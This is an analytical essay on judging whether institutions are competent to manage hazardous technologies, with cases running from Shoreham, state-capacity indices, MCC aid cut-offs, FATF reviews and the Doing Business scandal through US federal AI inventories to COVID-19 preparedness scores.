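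In 1987 the NRC changed its rule to deal with governments that refused to take part in emergency planning. If a company's plan fell short mainly for that reason, the NRC could presume that officials would do their best in a real emergency and generally follow the plan. Opponents could rebut this presumption, for example by offering a workable plan of their own that officials would actually use. A federal appeals court upheld the rule the next year.

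The presumption is reasonable about officials' intentions, since few sheriffs would ignore a radiation leak for political reasons, but it is much weaker about their ability. Officials who have never practised with a plan may follow it badly, however hard they try. The company's own performance was also in doubt. An NRC licensing board ruled that a 1986 exercise had revealed fundamental flaws in the plan, not all of which could be blamed on the county.

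The NRC granted Shoreham a full-power licence in April 1989, but two months earlier the company had agreed with Cuomo to give up the plant in return for financial help, including higher electricity rates. The plant had cost more than $5 billion and had run only in low-power tests. The new rule removed the county's veto over the licence, but the state could still use its control over electricity rates to stop the plant.

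Seabrook, a plant in New Hampshire, met a similar refusal from Massachusetts, part of which lay within the emergency zone. The NRC licensed the plant in 1990, and it began commercial operation that year. Massachusetts did not regulate the New Hampshire company that ran the project, so it had much less bargaining power. The different outcomes at Shoreham and Seabrook depended at least as much on who held power over the companies as on how well anyone could carry out an evacuation.

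### Asking for a working institution

India's committee found the regulator's faults by reading safety files, and it could have made a similar review a condition for lifting the moratorium. After the reforms, outside scientists would read a new random sample of files. Suppose they read 20 recent decisions and the regulator passes if no more than two have serious errors. A regulator that mishandles 5 percent of its files would pass about 92 percent of the time, and one that mishandles 20 percent would pass about 21 percent of the time. If they read 50 files and allowed up to five with serious errors, those pass rates would be about 96 percent and 5 percent.

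Such a test assesses decisions, whereas creating a secretariat or adopting a law shows only that the government has acted on the advice. The committee recognised this when it warned that new laboratories would not help if the regulator lacked the expertise to judge their results. Reviewers should also visit some trial sites unannounced, because a regulator that knew its files would be read might take more care over the paperwork than over the sites.

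A long list of conditions is also less likely to be met in full. If each of IUCN's four groups of conditions had an independent 70 percent chance of being met within ten years, the chance of meeting all four in that time would be about 24 percent. That may suit people who want a permanent ban, but those who want better governance should drop the conditions that the institution cannot influence, or pursue them through other laws.

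### Vetoes, appeals and deadlines

People who live near a hazard may have a right to refuse it even if the operator is excellent. IUCN's resolution includes such a right by requiring respect for the consent of indigenous peoples and the agreement of communities that mining might affect. A rule meant to give somebody a veto should do so openly, and before a company has spent $5 billion. If the rule is instead meant to test competence, a refusal should count only as far as it makes the hazard harder to control. The assessor could then ask the refusing party for its reasons, test them, and see whether other people could do the work that party would have done.

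An appeal can also become a veto. Litigation over the Indian mustard has continued for four years since its approval, and Karol regretted that the wider case had taken two decades. Whichever side benefits from the rules in force during an appeal has little reason to hurry. A government could set a deadline for the decision and specify what happens if the court misses it, perhaps allowing a few monitored trials but no commercial planting.

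The two-year deadline that Nauru triggered pressed the International Seabed Authority to finish its regulations whether or not they were good enough. However, a moratorium with no end date lets a regulator that dislikes the technology leave its own faults uncorrected. Setting a date for an independent, published review would at least force the regulator to explain how it had used the time. If the reviewers found that it was still not competent, the halt could continue for a further limited period.

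### Moving to another jurisdiction

The Metals Company found another government to apply to, and doctors have similarly gone abroad for embryo procedures. Since 2015 Congress has repeatedly barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for heritable changes to embryos, which in practice also blocks mitochondrial donation. In 2016 a New York fertility doctor, John Zhang, reported a birth from mitochondrial donation after transferring the embryo to the mother in Mexico. People can also evade a rule without leaving the country, as with India's illegal cotton, if there are too few inspectors or farmers want the product badly enough.

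Evasion can cancel the benefit of a condition even when most operators obey it. Suppose ten projects would each have a 1 percent chance of a serious accident under a fairly good regulator, and a 5 percent chance under a lax one abroad. If the good regulator stops all ten and three move abroad, the expected number of accidents rises from 0.10 to 0.15. The halt does harm if more than two projects move. A halt works much better if moving is costly or impossible, as it is for an existing nuclear plant.

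A government can discourage operators from moving abroad by attaching the condition to something they still need. The FAA does this with access to American airports. A country that supported a pause on seabed mining could bar its companies from buying the metals, and a medical authority could withdraw the licence of a doctor who performed a banned procedure abroad. These measures depend on controlling a market or licence that people value. The United States could therefore do far more to stop a company from seeking a permit in Nauru than Nauru could do to stop one from seeking a permit in Washington.

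## What general measures of state capacity can show

Reading a regulator's files or sending a team to visit it takes time and money. Ratings of whole states are free, cover nearly every country and go back decades, so a government deciding which countries to trust with a hazardous technology would be tempted to use them. Whether it should depends on what political scientists measure as state capacity, and on how well a state's general ability predicts its handling of one hazard.

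### Four ways to judge a state

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama defines governance in *What Is Governance?* (2013) as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services, whether or not the government is democratic. An assessor could look at a state's procedures, resources or outputs, or at the autonomy of its officials, but Fukuyama has doubts about all four.

The main procedural question is whether the state hires and promotes officials on merit. But a bureaucracy can do this and still be very bad at getting things done.

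The usual measure of resources is tax revenue as a share of the economy, because collecting taxes takes ability and the money pays for everything else the government does. However, a low figure may reflect a choice to tax less. The United States raised much more during the two world wars than it does in peacetime. Some governments get most of their money from oil or foreign aid, and any government can waste what it collects. Fukuyama would therefore also look at officials' education and professional training.

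In "What Is Governance?", Francis Fukuyama rejects output measures of state capacity, such as test scores and health statistics. Test scores depend heavily on pupils' families and friends, so a country with good scores may have a strong society and an ordinary government. A police state may also have little street crime because it tortures suspects.

Autonomy means freedom from political micromanagement, and a state can have too little or too much of it. Officials bound by detailed rules cannot use their judgement. But the German armed forces before the First World War, and the Japanese before the Second, became so independent that they took over foreign policy. Fukuyama thinks skilled officials should have more freedom than unskilled ones, but admits that autonomy is very hard to measure.

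Fukuyama's critics disagree with him most about outputs. Rotberg (2014), in *Good Governance Means Performance and Results*, argues that what matters is the services people actually receive. Andrews (2014), in *An ends-means approach to looking at governance*, agrees that an assessor should start with results, because many governments adopt the recommended systems without working any better. In an essay for Hallerberg and Kayser's *Measuring Governance* (2013), Andrews answers part of Fukuyama's objection by comparing each country's child survival and health spending with those of countries at a similar income. Pakistan does well on this test, while the United States has good child survival but spends a lot to get it. The method works for child health because it can be compared across all countries, but few countries have had a nuclear accident, so there is almost nothing to compare for rare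 disasters.

Another critic, Rothstein (2013), in *The Three Worlds of Governance*, would instead judge governments by whether officials apply the law impartially. He leaves competence out of the definition so that researchers can test whether impartiality leads to competence. Fukuyama replies that an impartial state might still be unable to deliver services. Voeten (2013), in *Fukuyama on Measuring Governance*, notes another common complaint, that Fukuyama ignores governance by private organisations. This is a serious gap for a competence condition because private companies often run hazardous plants.

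*How can we measure state capacity?*, written by two specialists and published by the World Bank, sides with Fukuyama against measuring capacity by results, because it is hard to tell how much of a result a government caused. It proposes measuring how central agencies handle work such as budgeting, procurement and tax, using indicators of behaviour partly to avoid rewarding isomorphic mimicry, in which a government copies the outward forms of working institutions without their function.

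### Estimating something nobody can observe

In *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, Hanson and Sigman (2021) treat state capacity as a hidden quantity that affects many things we can observe. They divide it into extractive capacity (raising revenue), coercive capacity (keeping order and defending the country) and administrative capacity (making policy, delivering services and regulating business). They chose 21 indicators of these three dimensions, including tax revenue, military spending, how often a country holds a census, and experts' ratings of its bureaucracy. Their data cover up to 163 countries a year from 1960 to 2015. Few countries have data for all 21 indicators, and the median for a country in a given year is 12.

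The model assumes a simple relationship for each indicator:

indicator = baseline + weight × capacity + error

Each indicator has a weight, which is how strongly it responds to state capacity. Nobody knows the weights or the capacities beforehand, so a computer tries many combinations and records which ones fit the data well. This Bayesian method starts from loose assumptions about plausible values and updates them with the data. For each country and year, it produces a range of values for capacity and shows which are most probable.

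Some indicators are much more informative than others. Experts' ratings of bureaucratic quality have a correlation of 0.81 with the final capacity estimates (1 is a perfect match and 0 is none). The number of police officers per person has a correlation of only 0.03, perhaps because weak or threatened governments also hire many police.

Hanson and Sigman also tried to estimate two or three dimensions, but only the one-dimensional model consistently gave stable results. They take this as a sign that the three abilities support one another, since a state needs officials to collect taxes and taxes to pay officials. The result could also mean that the available indicators are too crude to tell the abilities apart.

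The estimates can separate strong states from weak ones. Hanson and Sigman's *The State Capacity Dataset* ranks Denmark first and Somalia last for 2010. The estimates are much less useful for ranking countries with similar scores, because their uncertainty ranges overlap. These ranges also cover only some of the uncertainty. They widen when indicators are missing or disagree, but not when all the indicators share a fault. Hanson and Sigman warn that experts may rate a bureaucracy highly because they know the country's economy is growing. If many experts do this, their ratings will agree and the estimate will look more precise than it is.

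Hanson and Sigman checked their estimates of state capacity against an experiment in which other researchers mailed ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries to see whether the postal service would return them, as it should. About 60 percent came back. A country with one more point of capacity, on a scale of roughly five points, returned about 21 percentage points more of the letters than another country with the same income. The postal workers did not know they were being tested, so this is good evidence that the estimates reflect everyday administration.

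They also found that countries with one more point of capacity in 1960 had about 12 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 births in 2010, after controlling for initial income, democracy and taxes. This is weaker evidence of predictive validity than it looks, because experts made some of the 1960 ratings long afterwards, when they knew how the countries had turned out.

### The Worldwide Governance Indicators

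The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators are the best-known ratings of this kind. They give more than 200 countries and territories separate scores for six things:

- voice and accountability
- political stability and absence of violence
- government effectiveness
- regulatory quality
- rule of law
- control of corruption.

Each score combines many other ratings and surveys, giving more weight to the more precise ones. MCC's *Control of Corruption Indicator* lists 24 possible sources for the corruption score, including household surveys, business surveys and the judgements of risk analysts.

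Fukuyama complains that nobody can say what such a mixture measures. China, for example, was in the 60th percentile for government effectiveness in 2010. That score describes neither its national economic management, which he considers "nothing short of miraculous", nor the many local governments he considers very poor. Andrews reports further criticisms, including that the indicators favour particular policies, such as business-friendly regulation, and that they mostly reflect how rich a country is.

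Hanson and Sigman's estimates of state capacity correlate at 0.91 with the World Bank's government effectiveness score. This agreement is reassuring, but the two measures share some sources, so they are partly redundant as evidence.

Gisselquist (2013) argues in *Evaluating governance indexes* that critics worry too much about the weights in an index and too little about basic questions, such as whether the index is relevant to the decision at hand. The World Bank's indicators may be good enough to study economic growth across 150 countries, but it is much harder to decide whether one country is competent enough to deploy a risky technology.

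### A cut-off in practice

The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US aid agency, has for two decades given large grants, usually over five years, to poorer countries it considers well governed. Under MCC's *Selection Criteria and Methodology Report for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), a country must pass at least 11 of 22 indicators. For most indicators, passing means scoring above the median for countries with similar incomes. The country must also pass a test of personal freedom, and either the corruption indicator or a new one on government accountability.

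Under the earlier, stricter corruption rule, a country that failed this one indicator failed overall. The Center for Global Development's *MCC Has a Corruption Problem* (2017) reports that corruption had ruled out more countries than any other factor. In *Hating on the MCC's Corruption Hard Hurdle* (2014), Kenny and a co-author compare the rule to making staff wear watches that may be ten minutes wrong and then firing someone for being a minute late.

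For fiscal year 2026, the median corruption score in the middle income group was −0.57. São Tomé and Príncipe scored 0.36, so it was 0.93 above the line. Suppose that scores typically miss the true value by 0.2, with errors in either direction equally likely and large ones rare (a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2). São Tomé and Príncipe would be in almost no danger of passing by mistake. The risk is much greater for countries near the line:

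| True distance from the line, above or below | Chance of a wrong result |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 31% |
| 0.2 | 16% |
| 0.4 | 2% |

If five countries were truly 0.1 above the line and five were 0.1 below it, we would expect about 1.5 false refusals and 1.5 false passes. Raising the line by 0.2 would cut the false passes to about 0.3 but increase the false refusals to about 3.5.

Repeated applications make false passes more likely. A country 0.1 below the line has a 31 percent chance of passing in one year. If the errors were independent from year to year, it would have a 77 percent chance of passing at least once in four years, but only a 16 percent chance of passing on the average of its four scores. The errors probably persist, though, because the same organisations rate the same countries every year. Trying again would then help an unqualified country less, but averaging would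 also correct fewer mistakes.

Another disadvantage of using a median to test competence is that a country can pass because others in its group got worse, and about half the group must fail even if every country in it is excellent. A relative standard makes sense for an agency with limited money to give away. But a reactor is no safer when other countries run theirs badly, so a regulator of a hazardous technology needs a fixed standard.

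MCC acknowledges in its rules that the data have gaps and lag behind events, and its board can look beyond the scores. This could help the board correct mistakes about countries near the passing line. But the board also considers foreign policy and opportunities for American businesses, so it can admit countries for reasons unrelated to how well they govern.

### Whether governments changed their conduct

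The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC) hoped that countries would reform to qualify for its aid. An early study by Johnson and Zajonc found that candidate countries improved about 25 percent more indicators after the agency's announcement than before. The inspector general's office at the US Agency for International Development said the study had too little data to support a firm conclusion (USAID OIG 2018). Öhler, Nunnenkamp and Dreher found a strong effect on corruption control straight after the announcement. The effect then seemed to weaken as countries became less certain about when they would get the money and how much.

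These two studies track scores, which can rise because people expect reform. The researchers Parks and Davis looked more directly at what governments did, spending ten years collecting 14,000 observations on how 118 countries responded to the eligibility rules. Parks reports in Brookings' *Where has the Millennium Challenge Corporation succeeded and failed to incentivize reform* that they found an effect in 45 of the countries between 2004 and 2010. The effect was stronger where the president or prime minister wanted to qualify and where technical experts had the authority to make changes. Governments that usually voted with the United States at the United Nations were less likely to reform, perhaps because they expected American money anyway.

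This is fairly good evidence that a cut-off can change conduct in some countries, mainly those where leaders already wanted reform. It doesn't show that the reforms worked, and the corruption score is not much help in finding out. *Hating on the Hurdle* (Dunning, Karver and Kenny, 2014) found that the score changes slowly and has an unclear relationship to reform efforts. A government could work hard on reform for years and stay below the cut-off, while another passed because of an old reputation.

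### From a whole state to one regulator

Dunning and colleagues also found that national governance scores poorly predicted how well individual aid projects performed. A hazardous technology raises the same problem, because one agency will oversee it and that agency may be much more or less capable than the rest of the state. Fukuyama cites research that measured capacity separately in more than 300 Brazilian federal agencies, since a national average would miss the country's well-known "islands of excellence". None of Hanson and Sigman's 21 indicators measures how well a country regulates a specific hazard.

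A country can rank high in general state capacity and still regulate a risky technology poorly. Hanson and Sigman's estimates put Japan 16th in the world in 2010, just behind the United States and the United Kingdom. The next year, the Fukushima accident exposed the failings of Japan's nuclear regulators.

A state can easily be better at collecting taxes than at regulating reactors. A tax office handles millions of cases a year, and the government soon notices if the money stops arriving. A nuclear regulator may go decades without a serious accident, whether it is competent or just lucky. It also needs engineers whom a tax office does not employ. And while a government has good reason to want effective tax collectors, it may prefer a weak nuclear regulator if it wants the industry to grow.

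A rule that relied on general capacity could also wrongly turn away a good regulator in a poor region. Fukuyama, for example, mentions a state in north-east Brazil that governed very well on little money.

General measures can still help an assessor decide how much more evidence to ask for. Suppose that 80 percent of high-capacity states and 30 percent of low-capacity states have a competent regulator for some hazard, and that 90 percent of competent regulators meet a certain indicator, as do 20 percent of incompetent ones. A regulator that meets the indicator is about 95 percent likely to be competent if its state has high capacity, but only 66 percent likely if its state has low capacity, so the assessor should ask the second regulator for more evidence.

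This calculation assumes that a country's reputation does not affect how assessors score its regulator. If they are more generous to regulators from countries they admire, they count the reputation twice, and the 95 percent is too high. They could reduce this bias by judging a sample of the regulator's decisions with the country's name removed.

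## How institutions can appear competent without being so

An institution that knows which indicator it will be judged on can improve its score without getting better at its job. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, this kind of gaming cut the probability that a passing institution was competent from 0.82 to 0.60. Institutions can copy the outward forms of effective institutions, prepare only for the test, falsify data or put pressure on the assessor. Each tactic requires a different check. For example, an audit that catches false records would not reveal that nobody enforces a genuine law.

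### Copying forms and carrying too much

The best-known account of copying comes from foreign aid. In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) ask how governments can spend decades on reform and still be unable to run schools or courts. They argue that a public organisation can keep its funders' support either by showing results or by adopting structures that experts abroad already consider best practice. Results come slowly in a weak state, but aid agencies have to report progress every year, and training sessions and new laws are easier to count. A ministry can therefore win its next grant without its staff doing anything differently. Pritchett and colleagues call this kind of copying isomorphic mimicry, a term borrowed from the sociology of organisations ("isomorphic" means having the same shape).

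An organisation that merely looks competent soon gets the same tasks as a competent one. Pritchett and colleagues call this premature load bearing, because the tasks demand more than the organisation can do. When it fails, the obvious remedies of a better policy, more training or more money may leave it as overloaded as before.

A competence condition could set off the same sequence. Suppose a regulator passes because it has copied a foreign nuclear law. The government then licenses a reactor, and the inspectors have to do work they have never done. The mistaken pass therefore both overlooks the regulator's weakness and adds to its workload.

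Pritchett and colleagues give examples from India and the Solomon Islands. In 1996, researchers found that 48 percent of teachers were absent from rural schools in selected Indian states. The government launched a national programme in 2001 that expanded budgets, repaired buildings, and hired and trained teachers. Enrolment rose, but when the researchers returned in 2008, their preliminary figure for absence was again 48 percent. In the Solomon Islands, foreign donors provided a modern courthouse that cost millions of dollars. The courts used it twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing.

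Mozambique is the clearest case of a country copying institutional forms. It rewrote its public finance laws, installed a modern information system, and outscored every African country except South Africa and Mauritius on an assessment designed by donors. But it averaged a B on the questions about laws and procedures and only a C on those about practice. Scoring form and practice separately exposed this gap, which an overall grade would have hidden. Interviews with the people who used the system helped explain it. Officials said that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

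Pritchett and colleagues also estimated how long weak states would take to catch up. They put countries on a scale of government effectiveness from 1, Somalia's level in 2008, to 10, Singapore's. Myanmar scored 2.5. If it began at 1 when it became independent in 1948, it had gained 1.5 points in 60 years, or 0.025 a year. At that rate it would need another 300 years to reach Singapore's level. For the 15 weakest countries, the average catch-up time across three such indicators was 672 years.

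### How the thesis could be wrong

These calculations suggest that state capability has grown slowly, but they don't show that mimicry is the reason, since war and poverty could have the same effect. The forecasts also assume that past rates will continue, so they would greatly overestimate the time needed by a country that stagnated for decades and then began to reform quickly.

The three cases are also limited as evidence, because Pritchett and colleagues chose them for their familiarity and all three are disappointments. A fair test would also count the countries that copied foreign institutions and did well. Mozambique's B and C might reflect a reform still in progress, since a government has to pass a law before officials can apply it. Telling delay from mimicry would require measuring the gap again some years later.

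In Devpolicy's *Isomorphic mimicry* (2011), Terence Wood makes a broader objection to a related paper by the same three researchers. He argues that governance scores make the situation look worse than it is, because health and education have improved in most of the poorest countries. Copied institutions may work well enough to allow this. Pritchett and colleagues acknowledge the improvements and accept that copying is right for some problems, such as supplying a vaccine. They object to copying for work that depends on many individual judgements, which would include inspecting a factory or a reactor. Wood's defence is also weaker for hazardous technologies, because a regulator that is right most of the time may still miss a fault that causes a disaster.

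A checklist of institutional forms can also underrate competent institutions. Dutch pupils perform at or slightly above the average for rich countries, although the state mostly funds a wide variety of schools rather than running one large central service. An assessor who looked for the usual education ministry might mark the Netherlands down, and the same mistake with a hazardous technology would mean refusing deployment to an institution that could manage it.

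### Laws, results and the date of the inspection

The largest body of evidence on the gap between form and function comes from the money-laundering reviews that FATF and its regional partner bodies carry out. Since 2013 these have scored technical compliance and effectiveness separately. A government can pass every law on the list and never prosecute anyone, and a single score could hide this. FATF (2022) gives the results for the first 120 jurisdictions:

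| | Technical compliance | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Members of regional bodies only | 73% | 14% |
| All | 76% | 21% |

The percentages are averages across the 40 recommendations and 11 outcomes, so they do not mean that 76 percent of countries passed every recommendation. Supervision is the outcome closest to the work of a safety regulator, and only 10 percent of countries did it effectively.

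Part of the gap comes from timing. FATF updates the technical ratings when a country fixes its laws after a review, but the effectiveness ratings in this comparison date from the original visit. On the recommendation about assessing risk, 51 percent of countries passed at the time of the visit and 75 percent after the updates. The real gap is probably smaller than in the table, though still wide.

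The reviews also show how governments can focus on passing an inspection instead of improving the work being inspected. FATF expects each country to study its own money-laundering risks and act on what it finds. In a sample of 59 countries, nearly two-thirds had finished their risk assessment in the year before the inspectors arrived, and about a third of these had finished it in the last six months before the visit. This left many governments no time to act on the findings.

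FATF exposed this by asking what officials had done with the assessment. Among countries that belong only to regional bodies, 42 percent passed the technical recommendation on risk at the original visit, but only 19 percent understood their risks and acted on them well enough to pass on effectiveness. Among FATF's own members, 76 percent passed the recommendation and 82 percent passed on effectiveness.

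Work rushed out before an inspection can still be genuine. More than half of the countries were doing their first risk assessment, and some might never have started without the deadline. But a new document is weak evidence of how an agency works. An assessor could ask what decisions officials have made because of it, such as moving inspectors to riskier banks, or check for such decisions a year later.

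It is harder to say whether separate scoring made countries more effective, because there is no earlier effectiveness figure comparable to the one for technical compliance, which rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent. Low effectiveness can put a country under closer FATF monitoring, which gives governments a reason to care about results, but FATF complained in 2022 that many countries still took a "tick box" approach to passing laws. A later FATF report found that 69 percent of assessed jurisdictions had major or structural weaknesses in investigating and prosecuting the financing of terrorism.

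According to FATF (2026), the current round of reviews puts more weight on results and gives countries a list of improvements with deadlines. Mothership's *S'pore improves on processes to counter financial crime since last review* (2026) reports that Singapore was substantially effective on seven outcomes and moderately effective on four, an improvement on 2016. That is encouraging, but Singapore is one rich and unusually well-run country, and it might have improved anyway. Separate scores have clearly helped assessors see the problem, but there is much less evidence that they have helped countries fix it.

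### How World Bank staff altered a ranking

FATF's reviews depend on the assessor reporting what it finds. The World Bank's Doing Business report shows what can happen when an assessor does not. It ranked 190 economies by how their regulations affected local firms, and governments cared a great deal about their rank. The World Bank (2021) ended it after an inquiry by the law firm WilmerHale. WilmerHale's report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), is based on a review of 80,000 documents and interviews with more than three dozen current and former employees.

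In October 2017 the Doing Business team approved a final report that put China in 85th place, down from 78th. The Bank's leaders were then negotiating a capital increase in which they expected China to play a key role. Aides to the president asked the team to try adding Hong Kong's data, which would have lifted China to 70th. The chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled this out for political reasons. The team then considered using only the better of the scores for Beijing and Shanghai, but this would also have raised other countries' scores.

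A small group of team leaders finally unlocked the data tables and changed three entries. They looked for entries that were open to reasonable dispute and could be changed without affecting other countries, such as the credit China received for a law on secured loans. The changes raised China's score by nearly one point, enough to return it to 78th place.

Staff also altered the 2020 edition, raising Saudi Arabia's score to move it past Jordan on a list of the most improved countries. They withheld credit for three of Azerbaijan's reforms, although an internal check had confirmed most of that country's data. Azerbaijan lost nearly two points and its place on the list as a result. If a licence had depended on these scores, falsification could have caused false refusals as well as false passes.

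Machen and colleagues recommend regular audits by outsiders and suggest publishing the underlying data. Either might have caught a crudely invented score, but experts disagreed about the Chinese law, so an outside researcher could have found the altered score reasonable. A locked copy of the approved report and a log of later changes would have revealed much more, because anyone comparing the two versions would have seen three late edits, all in favour of the same country.

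### Pressure on the assessor

The staff who changed the data knew it was wrong. Machen and colleagues found that these staff believed the orders came from the top of the Bank and feared losing their jobs, which for some on short-term contracts could also have meant leaving the United States. Nearly all of them described a climate of fear under the manager who oversaw the 2020 changes.

People can be pressured without an explicit order. The inquiry found no proof that the president, Jim Yong Kim, directly told anyone to make improper changes, but concluded that his aides probably did what they thought he wanted. It did not accuse Chinese officials of acting improperly. Georgieva told Devex that she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role.

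The Bank's conflict of interest was also financial, because it sold advice to governments, including Saudi Arabia's, on improving the conditions that the report measured. A higher score made the advice look effective. The FAA had a similar conflict when it helped Mexico's aviation regulator and then judged the results. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a way to reduce this kind of conflict.

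Paul Romer, the economist responsible for the 2017 edition, recalls in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that he had expressed concern about how easily the rankings could be manipulated. Yet the irregularities in both editions came to light inside the Bank only in June 2020. Team members did not raise their concerns with management until the manager they feared had left. A safe way to report outside the chain of command might have exposed the pressure much sooner. Keeping draft rankings from senior leaders, as the inquiry suggested, would have made the pressure harder to apply. Written rules would also have helped, because some of the 2020 changes broke only unwritten customs, and employees who wanted to object had no clear rule to cite.

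### Approvals without safeguards in US government AI

Records of how US federal agencies use AI show a gap much like the one FATF found. In *Governance Readiness Gaps in Organizational AI Deployment* (2026), dos Santos and Mosconi studied 1,757 uses from the government's public inventory. Agencies reported that an internal review had approved most of these uses, but they reported substantive safeguards for only a small fraction. The researchers call this "governance theater". The gap remained when they sorted the uses by risk.

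Dos Santos and Mosconi also found that approvals were associated with more deployment and substantive safeguards with less. An agency in a hurry has a reason to collect approvals and skip the safeguards. But safeguards take time to build, and riskier systems may need more of them, so slower deployment could also mean that the safeguards are working.

In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) followed individual uses through successive inventories. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of blank answers about demographic data fell from 58 to 35 percent. Yet the number of entries that named the demographic variables used also fell, from 65 to 36, although the inventory had grown by more than two-thirds. An assessor who counted completed boxes would have seen progress even though the inventory gave less information about what the systems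 did with people's age or sex.

Agencies can also avoid reporting on a system's risks and safeguards by changing its category. Of 272 uses that agencies classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 44 were outside the top category in 2025, so agencies no longer had to report impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for them. Agencies moved 28 of these straight to "not high-impact" and gave no explanation for 18. They did have to justify moving a use to an intermediate category, but the Justice Department gave the same one-sentence justification for all 32 of its entries in that category. Some of these changes may have been correct, since the government had revised its definitions. Das and colleagues could trace the changes only by matching entries across years, and they recommend permanent identifiers and a stated reason for every reclassification.

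Agencies reported having established operator training for only 18 percent of the high-impact systems already in use. All these figures come from the agencies' own reports, which may not match what they did. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, left the training question blank for every system, which may mean that it had no training or only that nobody filled in the form. The inventory is poor evidence of competence until somebody checks a sample of the systems in person.

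### What each indicator costs to fake

These cases suggest a rough order, from the indicators that are cheapest to fake to the most expensive:

| Indicator | What faking it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on a form | A stock sentence | The Justice Department's 32 identical justifications |
| Laws, organisation charts and buildings | A vote or a grant | The Solomon Islands courthouse |
| Plans and risk assessments | Some months of work before the inspection | Late risk assessments in FATF reviews |
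| The institution's own records | Several people willing to falsify them and keep quiet | Changchun Changsheng's vaccine records |
| Scores from an outside assessor | Influence over the assessor | China's place in Doing Business |
| Outsiders' counts of daily work | Doing much of the work | Teachers' attendance in India |

Evidence of competence should count for more when it is harder for the institution itself to produce. A courthouse is expensive, but a government can get one easily if foreign donors pay for it. A count of daily work is imperfect too, because a teacher can turn up and not teach. But a school that wants to look good on teacher attendance has to get its teachers into the building, which is already an improvement.

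How much an outside score can be trusted depends on who is applying. A small country would struggle to influence the World Bank's leaders, so for most applicants these scores are fairly hard to fake. But a major shareholder in the Bank may get a better score without asking for anything improper. When an applicant has that much power over its assessor, an outside score may deserve little more trust than the applicant's own records.

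Indicators that are easy to satisfy are still useful for ruling institutions out. A regulator that has no legal powers and cannot produce an emergency plan, even with months of notice, is very unlikely to be ready for a reactor.

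## Whether preparedness scores predicted COVID-19 outcomes

COVID-19 reached nearly every country within a few months, and assessors had recently scored most of them on pandemic preparedness. Researchers therefore had a rare chance to test whether competence indicators predict outcomes in a disaster, by comparing the earlier scores with later deaths. Early studies found that better-prepared countries had more deaths, or that preparedness made no difference, while several later studies found that better-prepared countries had fewer deaths. Most of the disagreement comes from how researchers counted deaths and which countries they compared.

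### How assessors scored countries before 2020

The Global Health Security (GHS) Index came out in October 2019. Its makers were the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which is a nonprofit, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. They used public sources to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries, and combined the answers into a score from 0 to 100. The questions fall into six categories:

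- preventing outbreaks
- detecting and reporting them
- responding quickly
- the health system
- compliance with international norms
- the risk environment, which covers political, social and economic conditions.

The average score was 40.2. The United States came first with 83.5, and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

The Joint External Evaluation (JEE) is the voluntary outside evaluation in WHO's monitoring framework. The national government leads the process and outside experts check the results. They rate 49 indicators in 19 areas, from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity). WHO designed the JEE to help a country track its own progress, not to rank it against others. Researchers have still used it to rank countries, often by the ReadyScore, which averages scores across the 19 areas on a scale of 0 to 100.

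In *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) report a correlation of 0.82 between the two measures. The scores may be correlated because both are accurate or because both omit the same factors. Comparing them with countries' COVID-19 outcomes offered a way to test this.

### Early studies found more deaths in better-prepared countries

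Haider and colleagues began by looking at how quickly countries found their first case. By 20 February 2020, 26 countries had reported cases imported from China. The best-prepared group had taken a median of 26 days from the end of December, and the least-prepared group, which contained only two countries, had taken 27. Air traffic from the affected Chinese cities explained most of the variation, and the preparedness scores explained very little. But this comparison leaves out the worst performers, because a country that imported cases without noticing them would not be among the 26.

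The researchers then compared the scores with reported COVID-19 deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. The correlation was 0.31 for the GHS Index and 0.37 for the JEE, so countries with higher scores tended to have slightly higher death rates. Age explained much of this relationship. Each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with a death rate about 10 percent higher, and once the researchers adjusted for age and other differences, neither score predicted death rates.

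Keim and Lovallo (2021), in *Validity of the National Health Security Preparedness Index*, also found no reliable relationship between preparedness scores and excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. They compared the index's 2019 scores with excess deaths in the 50 American states and Puerto Rico. Comparing states avoids some of the problems of comparing countries, but the study covered only March to August 2020, when the virus had hit some states much harder than others.

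Timing made a large difference in Europe too. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, recalculated the correlation between the index and reported COVID-19 death rates in 20 European countries as the pandemic went on. The correlation was +0.52 in July 2020 and had disappeared by the end of that year. It was −0.55 in July 2021 and −0.71 at the end of 2021, meaning that countries with higher scores now tended to have lower death rates. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia had four of the five lowest death rates in July 2020 and four of the five highest a year later. Their early rates were low largely because the first wave had mostly missed them.

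Several early studies praised Vietnam's response, although the country had scored only 49.1 on the index. Its daily cases stayed mostly in single digits until April 2021 but had passed 13,000 by September. Goldschmidt concludes that the early studies were premature.

His own result only weakly supports the index, though. With 20 countries, a correlation of −0.55 is compatible with a true value from about −0.8 to −0.14. Income per person predicted excess deaths as well as the index did, with a correlation of −0.71 compared with −0.69 for the index. He did not test whether adding the index to income improved the prediction.

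### Familiar diseases and a new one

JEE scores do seem informative about ordinary outbreaks. *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* (Jain, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) found that, among 91 countries, those with higher scores had significantly fewer deaths from communicable diseases in 2019, even after adjusting for age, income, access to health care and several other factors. But three months into the COVID-19 pandemic, countries with higher scores had significantly more reported deaths from the virus, and at six and 12 months there was no clear relationship.

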